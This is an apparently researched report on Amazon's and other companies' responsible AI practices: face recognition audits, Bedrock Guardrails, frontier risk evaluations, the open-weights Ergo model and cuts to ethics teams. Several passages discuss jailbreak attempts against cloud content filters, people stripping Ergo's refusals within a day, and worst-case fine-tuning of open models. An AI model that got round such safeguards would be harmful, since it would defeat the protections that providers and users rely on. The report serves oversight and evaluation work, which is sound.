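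The ACLU had used Rekognition's default setting, which reports a match when the software's confidence is at least 80%. Matt Wood of AWS replied that the company recommended 99% for law enforcement. He reported that Amazon had repeated the test at 99% with a collection of more than 850,000 faces and found no false matches. A higher threshold reduces false matches but also misses more genuine ones. Amazon did not require the 99% setting, and in January 2019 the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, a well-known Rekognition customer, told Gizmodo that it did not use a confidence threshold.

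### The 2019 audit and the police moratorium

Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini tested a different function in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). They asked several companies' software to classify the sex of people in 1,270 photographs of African and European members of parliament, the set that Buolamwini and Gebru had used to test IBM and Microsoft. These were the error rates:

| Group | Amazon | Microsoft, after an update |
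| --- | --- | --- |
| Darker-skinned women | 31.4% | 1.5% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 7.1% | 0.3% |
| Darker-skinned men | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women was 20.8% before the first study named the company. Raji and Buolamwini took the later improvement as a sign that public audits work. Some of that improvement could have come from tuning the software for this kind of photograph, but Amazon's results show that the problem was avoidable.

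Amazon objected that classifying a face is a different task from identifying a person, and that the researchers had tested an outdated version of Rekognition and ignored the company's advice on confidence thresholds. Buolamwini replied that the software returned a label for every face, so its wrong labels counted as errors, and that bias in one face analysis product was a reason to check the others. A group of AI researchers, including Yoshua Bengio, defended the audit and called on Amazon to stop selling Rekognition to the police.

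Amazon was right that the audit did not measure how often police searches would name the wrong person. Its objection about thresholds is weaker, because a 99% threshold for matching faces does not correct a wrong guess about someone's sex. Amazon had not let the US government's standards institute, NIST, run its usual tests on Rekognition, so outsiders had little better evidence.

On June 10, 2020, two days after IBM's letter to Congress on facial recognition, Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition. It said it hoped Congress would use the time to pass rules. Congress did not, and in May 2021 Amazon extended the moratorium until further notice.

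The moratorium is narrower than Amazon's announcement suggested. Under AWS's service terms, it covers face comparison by police departments in criminal investigations, with an exception for finding missing people. Police can still use Rekognition to find objects in images. In January 2024, FedScoop reported that the FBI was starting a project to use Rekognition to search lawfully obtained images for items such as weapons. Amazon said this did not break the moratorium, which is correct under the terms as written.

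### What AWS leaves to customers

AWS began publishing service cards in November 2022, and one of the first covered face matching in Rekognition. A card describes a service's intended uses and limitations, how AWS tested it, and how to get good results. In its card for Nova 2 Lite, AWS recommends that customers test the model on their own content for each use. This is sound advice, because a model that summarizes meeting notes well may make serious mistakes with medical records. But a customer can buy the service without reading the card or running any tests.

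AWS's customer contracts include an acceptable use policy that requires customers to follow the company's Responsible AI Policy, according to ConductAtlas' *AWS Acceptable Use Policy*, a page that tracks changes to company terms. That policy bans uses such as deliberate disinformation and unlawful surveillance. Customers who use AI for consequential decisions, such as hiring or lending, must assess the risks and provide suitable testing and human oversight.

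AWS's service terms let it ask customers to remove prohibited content, but AWS first has to know the content exists. When customers use SageMaker, AWS's machine learning platform, to deploy Nova models they have customized through Forge, classifiers check for signs of abuse. *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection* explains that this process is fully automated, with no human review of prompts or answers. This protects customers' confidential data, but it also means that no AWS employee can read a borderline conversation and judge whether a question about explosives came from a mining company or someone planning an attack.

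### A prompt passing through Guardrails

Bedrock Guardrails is a set of filters that customers can put around a model. It became generally available in 2024, and each customer decides which filters to use and how strict to make them. For example, a bank might use it with an assistant that answers questions about accounts, in case someone types in a card number and asks which shares to buy.

Content filters check the message for hate, insults, sexual material, violence, misconduct and attempts to override the assistant's instructions. For each category, a classifier rates its confidence that the message is harmful as low, medium or high. At the strictest setting, the filter blocks messages with any of these ratings, and at the most lenient it blocks only those rated high.

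The bank can also write a short description of a denied topic, such as investment advice, and add a few examples. The filter would then probably block the question about shares and show the customer a message the bank had written in advance. If the customer had asked only about a payment, the message could have gone through. A filter for personal data would find the card number and either block the message or replace the number with a label.

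The same kinds of filter then check the model's answer. The bank can add a grounding check, which compares the answer with the documents the model received and scores how well they support it. A second score measures whether the answer addresses the question. If the bank sets a threshold of 0.7, Guardrails blocks an answer that scores 0.6. The check cannot detect a mistake in the documents, so an answer that repeats an outdated interest rate from them would pass.

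### Checking an answer with logic

Automated reasoning checks, which Amazon made generally available in August 2025, differ from the other filters by testing an assistant's answers against formal rules. A language model first translates a customer's written policy into these rules, which the customer can inspect and correct. When the assistant answers a question, a language model translates the conversation into the same terms, and a program called a solver checks whether the answer agrees with the rules.

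Take an invented company whose employees qualify for parental leave only if they work full time and have been there at least 12 months. An employee says she works full time and joined eight months ago, and the assistant tells her she qualifies. The solver receives:

- Rule R: qualifies if and only if (full-time and months ≥ 12)
- Facts F: full-time, and months = 8
- Claim C: qualifies

It then checks whether all of these could be true together. If R, F and C can't all be true, the claim is wrong, as it is here. If R, F and "not C" can't all be true, the claim must be right. If both combinations are possible, the answer depends on a missing fact, as it would if the employee had been there 14 months but never mentioned whether she worked full time.

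The solver is exact, but the translations can be wrong. If the written policy has an exception for employees who transferred from another branch and the formal rule omits it, the solver will reject a correct answer. The check reports its finding without blocking the answer, so the customer's own software must determine whether to correct the answer.

Amazon advertises up to 99% verification accuracy. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless et al., 2025), from AWS, reports more than 99% soundness, meaning that the method almost never approves an invalid statement. This is valuable for a bank or hospital, but soundness does not measure how many valid statements the method fails to approve. A very cautious checker could be sound while approving few answers.

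### Missed attacks and blocked customers

The best-known outside score for Guardrails comes from Lakera, which sells a competing filter. In 2025, Lakera gave it about 89% on a test of detecting prompt injection. The score averages accuracy on attacks and on harmless text, so it doesn't show whether Guardrails more often missed attacks or flagged harmless text.

Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported the two kinds separately in 2025. It tested the filters of three large cloud AI platforms at their strictest settings, using 123 jailbreak attempts and 1,000 harmless prompts. It did not name the platforms, so its results are evidence about cloud filters in general rather than about Guardrails:

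| Platform | Jailbreaks the input filter blocked | Harmless prompts it blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 53% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 91% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 92% | 13.1% |

The difference between blocking 0.6% and 13.1% of harmless prompts is very large in use. If 100 of every 100,000 prompts are jailbreaks, platform 2 catches 91 of them and blocks about 600 harmless prompts, while platform 3 catches 92 and blocks about 13,000. A customer who saw thousands of false alarms would be tempted to loosen the filter, which Guardrails allows AWS customers to do.

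### Amazon's three critical capabilities

Content filters deal with everyday harms. Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework*, published for the Paris AI summit in February 2025, covers severe risks that come with more capable models. Amazon set one threshold for each of three critical capabilities:

| Capability | Threshold |
| --- | --- |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons | Expert-level guidance that would let a non-expert reliably make and use such a weapon |
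| Offensive cyber operations | Help that would let a moderately skilled attacker find new, valuable software flaws and automate attacks on them |
| Automated AI research and development | Replacing human researchers and fully automating the development of frontier models that pose severe risks |

A model reaches the weapons or cyber threshold only if it provides materially more help than other public tools and research. Amazon's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* submission to a voluntary G7 reporting program describes "maximal capability assessments," which are designed to bring out the most a model can do. A model that reaches a threshold needs additional safeguards before release.

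These are high thresholds. A model could greatly help a trained biologist develop a new weapon without crossing Amazon's CBRN threshold, which concerns non-experts. That model would be high risk under Microsoft's framework. Amazon's AI research threshold requires full automation, so a model that did most of a laboratory's research under human direction would also fall below it.

### The evaluation of Nova Premier

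Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier*, reported the first full evaluation under the framework. They combined three kinds of test:

- Automated benchmarks measure whether a model knows relevant facts or can complete set tasks. They are cheap to repeat, but knowing the right answer to a biology question is far from making a weapon.
- In expert red teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from the model and judge whether its answers would work.
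- Uplift studies compare people who use the model with people who have only other resources, such as a search engine.

An uplift study most closely matches the wording of the CBRN threshold, but it is expensive and needs many participants. Suppose 4 of 20 people produce a workable plan with a search engine and 6 of 20 do so with the model. The uplift is 10 percentage points, but groups this small could easily differ that much by chance.

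Krishna and colleagues concluded that Nova Premier was safe for public release, which is easy to believe because it was well behind the best models of its time. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* adds that outside specialists tested the model on chemical, biological and nuclear scenarios and that it stayed below the CBRN threshold. The security company Alice also red-teamed it by hand in eight categories, including fairness and privacy.

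Amazon was still largely evaluating itself. Members of its Nova Responsible AI team wrote the evaluation, including Rahul Gupta, who leads responsible AI for the AGI organization. His group's work runs from pre-training to evaluation, according to the University of Washington's *Building trust into AI*. People who helped make a model safe know where to look for faults, but they also have a reason to hope they find none.

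Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise for the next generation in *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework*. The nonprofit evaluator METR agreed that Nova 2 Lite was below the threshold for automated AI research, but it relied mainly on Amazon's own results. Its review is therefore a useful second opinion on how Amazon interpreted its tests, but not an independent measurement.

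### What Amazon tested before it released Ergo

These controls are designed for models that Amazon runs. Amazon's open-weights model of December 2026, Ergo, can run on anyone's machines, where Amazon's abuse detection can't monitor it. A company can send text from a privately hosted model to Guardrails for checking, but that would defeat the purpose for customers who downloaded Ergo to keep their data in house.

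Amazon's launch results for Ergo cover coding, science, office work, speed and cost. Amazon appears not to have published a critical-risk evaluation of Ergo like the ones for its Nova models, so the public can't tell what it tested or how close the model came to each threshold. It may well have run the tests. Krishna and colleagues write that the framework requires an assessment of every release, and in September 2026 an Amazon spokesperson said that releasing a model safely takes rigorous testing and strong safeguards (IT之家's *亚马逊：AI模型必须经过严格测试，确认足够安全才能发布* (2026), citing Bloomberg). The reports on Nova Premier and Nova 2 Lite appeared at least several weeks after the models, so one on Ergo may follow.

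A late report would be much less useful for Ergo than for Nova Premier, because Amazon could still have restricted Nova Premier if outside experts had found a serious gap in the evaluation.

OpenAI's work on gpt-oss, the open-weights model it released in August 2025, is an example of a suitable test. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI trained the model to be as dangerous as possible. For biology, OpenAI trained it on tasks related to creating threats and let it browse the web. For cybersecurity, OpenAI trained it to solve hacking challenges. Even then, gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI's closed o3 model, which was below the company's "high" capability level. This method suits open weights because it assumes that someone will remove the refusals, as people did with Ergo within a day.

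The best argument that Ergo adds little danger is that people could already download a stronger model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro. In Amazon's own tests, Kimi completed 63.3% of the command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0, compared with 46.2% for Ergo. Ergo also scored less than half as high as Opus 5.5 on FrontierML, a machine learning benchmark, so it is probably far from automating AI research. These scores are almost no evidence about biological risks. They are less reassuring about cyberattacks, because Amazon built Ergo to work through long software tasks without help, and finding and exploiting a flaw is such a task.

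A server that can run Ergo sells for $400,000 to $500,000, according to Gupta in *Amazon’s Ergo puts a price on keeping AI data in house*. That price will deter some casual misusers, but a criminal group could rent a server by the hour.

Amazon has more influence over large hosting companies. Ergo's licence requires them to get Amazon's agreement before offering the model as a service, and Amazon could use those agreements to require filters and abuse monitoring. Everyone else who uses Ergo has to follow its acceptable use policy, but Amazon has no technical means of checking a private copy.

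## How responsible AI teams are organized, and how they were cut

Amazon's responsible AI specialists work inside the group that builds its models, while Microsoft sends its hardest cases to a central office. Most large companies combine several of these arrangements:

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who can delay a launch | What information it gets | How it usually fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
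| Central office (Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI) | Headquarters | The office, if executives give it that power | What product teams report, often late | Its rules are too general, or it learns of a problem after the launch date is fixed |
| Advisory committee (Microsoft's Aether) | The members' own departments | Executives only | Cases that someone chooses to bring to it | Executives ignore it or stop asking |
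| Specialists inside a product team (Amazon's Nova Responsible AI team) | The product group | The product's managers | Nearly everything about one product, early | The specialists' boss has a launch date to meet |
| Hub with local representatives (IBM's ethics board and its focal points) | Headquarters and the divisions | The hub, if it has the power and hears about the case | Early warnings from each division | Representatives have other jobs and don't pass cases on |

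Who funds a responsible AI team matters because a product manager can give an in-house specialist other work, but can't cut a central office's budget. A central hub with representatives in the product teams looks like the best design in theory, since it gets information early and keeps some independence. It works only if the representatives have time for the job and the hub can block a launch.

### What people in these jobs reported

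*Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020) describes interviews with 26 people at 19 organizations, most of them based in the United States. The interviews excluded people who did only research. Fourteen of the 26 worked on responsible AI without a team, and 11 did it as volunteers on top of their official jobs. Some volunteers couldn't work out how to get credit for it in their performance reviews.

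Most of the organizations acted only under outside pressure, so some staff asked in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news site, found out. Several companies created a full-time team only after volunteers had looked into possible bias in a model being prepared for release.

The researchers also ran a workshop at which 13 small groups discussed how to improve such a company. Several groups wanted employees, internal committees and board members all to have a veto that nobody could overrule. No large AI company is known to offer a veto that strong.

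*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on 25 interviews, mostly with current or former ethics workers at technology and consulting firms. Their colleagues were usually friendly, but the ethics workers had no authority to require changes. One said that sometimes no vice president would support the team if it got in the way of a launch. A director outside AI ethics had never consulted his company's fairness team, although academics had repeatedly criticized the company's algorithms for racial bias.

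Companies also reward what they can count, such as revenue and monthly users. An intern had to prove that leaving a harmful feature alone would cost the company more than restricting it, and never saw anyone manage to do so. Engineers given a fairness tool asked what score they had to reach, 80% or 85%, and often there was no clear answer. Some ethics workers avoided the word "ethics" and presented their advice as a way to make a better product.

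Frequent reorganizations broke up the personal relationships that ethics workers relied on in place of formal power. One interviewee, an intern, had three bosses in three months. Another quit because he expected to become a whistleblower without protection.

Both studies are better evidence of how this work fails than of how often it fails. The researchers found many participants through other participants, and neither study names the employers. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, many of whom declined because of non-disclosure agreements or legal advice. People with complaints may have been more willing to talk, but some with the worst experiences may have been unable to do so.

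The findings are most worrying for specialists inside product teams, who report to the managers whose launches they might delay. Several companies moved toward that arrangement when they cut or broke up their separate teams.

### The cuts of 2022 to 2024

Microsoft's Ethics and Society team had about 30 engineers, designers and philosophers at its peak in 2020. Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* reports that a reorganization in October 2022 left about seven, and that most of the others moved to different jobs at Microsoft. John Montgomery, a vice president, told the team that Nadella and Scott were pressing to get OpenAI's models to customers "at a very high speed." He also said the team would not go away. On March 6, 2023, Microsoft told the remaining members that it was eliminating the team, as part of 10,000 job cuts across the company.

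Microsoft publicly explained the team's closure by saying that its product teams now had people accountable for applying its AI principles, as Meyer (2023) also reported in *Microsoft's A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal*. Natasha Crampton confirmed the closure that May in the same announcement that promised more hiring for responsible AI, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Ramping Up Its 'Responsible AI Program'* (2023).

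Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and laid off about half its staff the next week. CNBC reported that only one member of the ethical AI team remained. Rumman Chowdhury, a co-author of Rakova's study, had directed the team. Musk said he had no choice about the layoffs because Twitter was losing more than $4 million a day, but he gave no separate reason for cutting this team.

Twitch, Amazon's video-streaming service, cut its ethical AI team in March 2023, when it laid off just over 400 people. The Financial Times reported that all teams working on AI products would become accountable for bias. Twitch's chief executive, Dan Clancy, blamed the wider layoffs on disappointing growth in users and revenue. Press reports didn't give the team's size or say whether any members moved to other jobs.

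In September 2022 Meta closed its Responsible Innovation team, which had about two dozen members, and told the Wall Street Journal that most would do similar work elsewhere in the company, though it did not guarantee them jobs. In November 2023 it split up its Responsible AI team, The Information reported, moving most members to generative AI products and others to AI infrastructure. Meta said they would continue to support responsible AI work across the company. Business Insider had reported earlier that layoffs had shrunk the team and that it had little autonomy.

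Google mostly moved its responsible AI staff to other parts of the company. Its Responsible Innovation team checked projects against the company's AI principles. In January 2024, Wired reported that the team's leader had left and that Google had transferred about 90% of the staff to Trust and Safety, the department that fights abuse of its services. Wired found no sign of layoffs and could not learn the reason for the changes. That April, Google moved other responsible AI teams from its research division to Google DeepMind to bring them closer to the people building its models.

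### Changes in 2025 and 2026

Meta later reduced human review more directly. In May 2025 NPR reported, citing internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its assessments of privacy and other risks in product changes. Meta said people would still judge new and complex cases. In October, according to press reports, it cut jobs in its risk organization and told staff that automated checks had replaced some manual reviews.

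Amazon cut some roles in its AGI organization in July 2026. PYMNTS's *Amazon Trims AGI Team to Focus on Core Initiatives* quotes the company as saying it was concentrating on the work that mattered most to customers. The organization included the Nova Responsible AI team, but there is no public evidence that the cuts affected it.

The documented growth in Microsoft's responsible AI work since 2025 has been in training and outside partnerships. Its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* says nearly 20,000 engineers, policymakers and customers received training. The company also recruited 18 universities to a red-teaming alliance.

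### Did fewer specialists mean less oversight?

When Microsoft closed Ethics and Society, it dismissed a small part of its responsible AI staff, and its sensitive-use reviews later became more frequent. But the team had done different work from the reviewers. A former employee told Platformer that product staff would read the central office's principles and not know how to apply them. The team showed them how, and wrote rules where none existed. It also designed Judgment Call, a role-playing game that helped designers imagine how a product might harm people. A reviewer who checks a nearly finished product against existing rules is less likely to find a harm that no rule mentions.

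In 2022, for example, the team examined Bing Image Creator, which used OpenAI's DALL-E model. The researchers found that a prompt with an artist's name and a medium, such as painting, could produce pictures almost impossible to tell from the artist's own. They proposed blocking the names of living artists and creating a marketplace that would offer an artist's work to anyone who searched for the artist's name. Employees said Microsoft did neither before launching the tool in test countries. Microsoft replied that it had modified the tool to address the concerns in the team's memo.

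This suggests that the team Microsoft lost could give early warnings but could not stop a launch. Montgomery had a reasonable argument for moving people into product teams, where they could influence designs earlier. But they would then work for managers under the same pressure to ship quickly that he had described. Only about seven people remained on the team when Bing Chat launched, so it is impossible to know whether a full team would have prevented its problems.

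The loss is clearer at Twitter, where the ethical AI team had published audits of the company's software. In 2021 the team found that an automatic photo-cropping tool slightly favored women over men and white people over Black people, and Twitter largely stopped using it. Twitter published part of its recommendation code in March 2023, but that month its prices for data access started at $42,000 a month. Most researchers could not afford that, so they could read the code but not measure its effects.

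Google's reviewers kept their jobs, so the change may have mattered less there, although some staff told Wired they did not know how reviews would work afterwards. Meta's case is harder to judge because its specialists may have had more influence inside the generative AI group than in a separate team with little autonomy, but the company no longer had one group responsible for looking across all its AI products.

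### What outside measures cover

Companies rarely say how large their responsible AI teams are or which launches those teams stopped. Outsiders have mostly measured promises, disclosures and published policies instead. A dash means the index did not include the company.

| Company | Seoul commitments | Framework for severe risks | Transparency Index, December 2025 (out of 100) | AI Safety Index, July 2026 |
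| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | Signed | Yes | — | — |
| Amazon | Signed | Yes | 39 | — |
| Apple | Did not sign | No | — | — |
| Nvidia | Joined later | Yes | — | — |
| IBM | Signed | Only a summary of its existing governance | 95 | — |
| Naver | Signed | Yes | — | — |
| Samsung | Signed | Only for AI on devices | — | — |
| Anthropic | Signed | Yes | 46 | C+ |
| Google | Signed | Yes | 41 | C |
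| OpenAI | Signed | Yes | 35 | C |
| Meta | Signed | Yes | 31 | D+ |

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for severe risks and not to develop or deploy a system if they could not reduce its risks enough (Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*). Four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted 12 published frameworks by December 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories with nothing published, including Mistral and China's Zhipu, now called Z.ai. The remaining two of the 20 signatories are IBM and Samsung. LG, SK Telecom, SoftBank and NTT are not signatories.

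Publishing a framework is an easy standard to meet, because a company can write vague thresholds or change them later. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached a dangerous level. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index checks whether companies disclose 100 kinds of information, such as where they got their training data and how people use their models. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) report that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, but they had made the test stricter, so companies did not necessarily become that much more secretive.

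IBM scored 95 in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the highest score in the index's history. Amazon scored 39, down two points from the previous year, and received no points for basic information about its model, such as size and design. Amazon has since published the size and design of Ergo, which should help its next score. The index omitted Apple, Nvidia and Microsoft, though Microsoft had scored 62 in 2024 with its small Phi-2 model. Wan and colleagues contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Only 30% of those contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before.

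The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, had seven experts grade nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to June 3, 2026. Anthropic came first with a C+. Meta, which had broken up its Responsible AI team, rose from sixth to fourth, partly because it had published a more detailed framework. Z.ai and Alibaba got a D−, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company scored above a D+ on existential safety, which concerns plans for keeping very advanced AI under control.

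The index omits Microsoft, Amazon, Apple, Nvidia, IBM and every Korean and Japanese developer. The omission made some sense when these companies mainly sold other labs' models, but it is harder to justify now that Microsoft has pre-trained a model close to OpenAI's.

IBM discloses far more about its models than Amazon, but Amazon has a framework for severe risks and has published tests under it. Disclosure may matter more to customers of a company that builds small models for businesses, but the framework and its tests are more important for a developer of frontier models.

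The Future of Life Institute's reviewers also looked at who can stop a release. They recommended that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override its Safety Advisory Group, and found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of executives. It is also unclear from Microsoft's public documents whether its Office of Responsible AI could do so.
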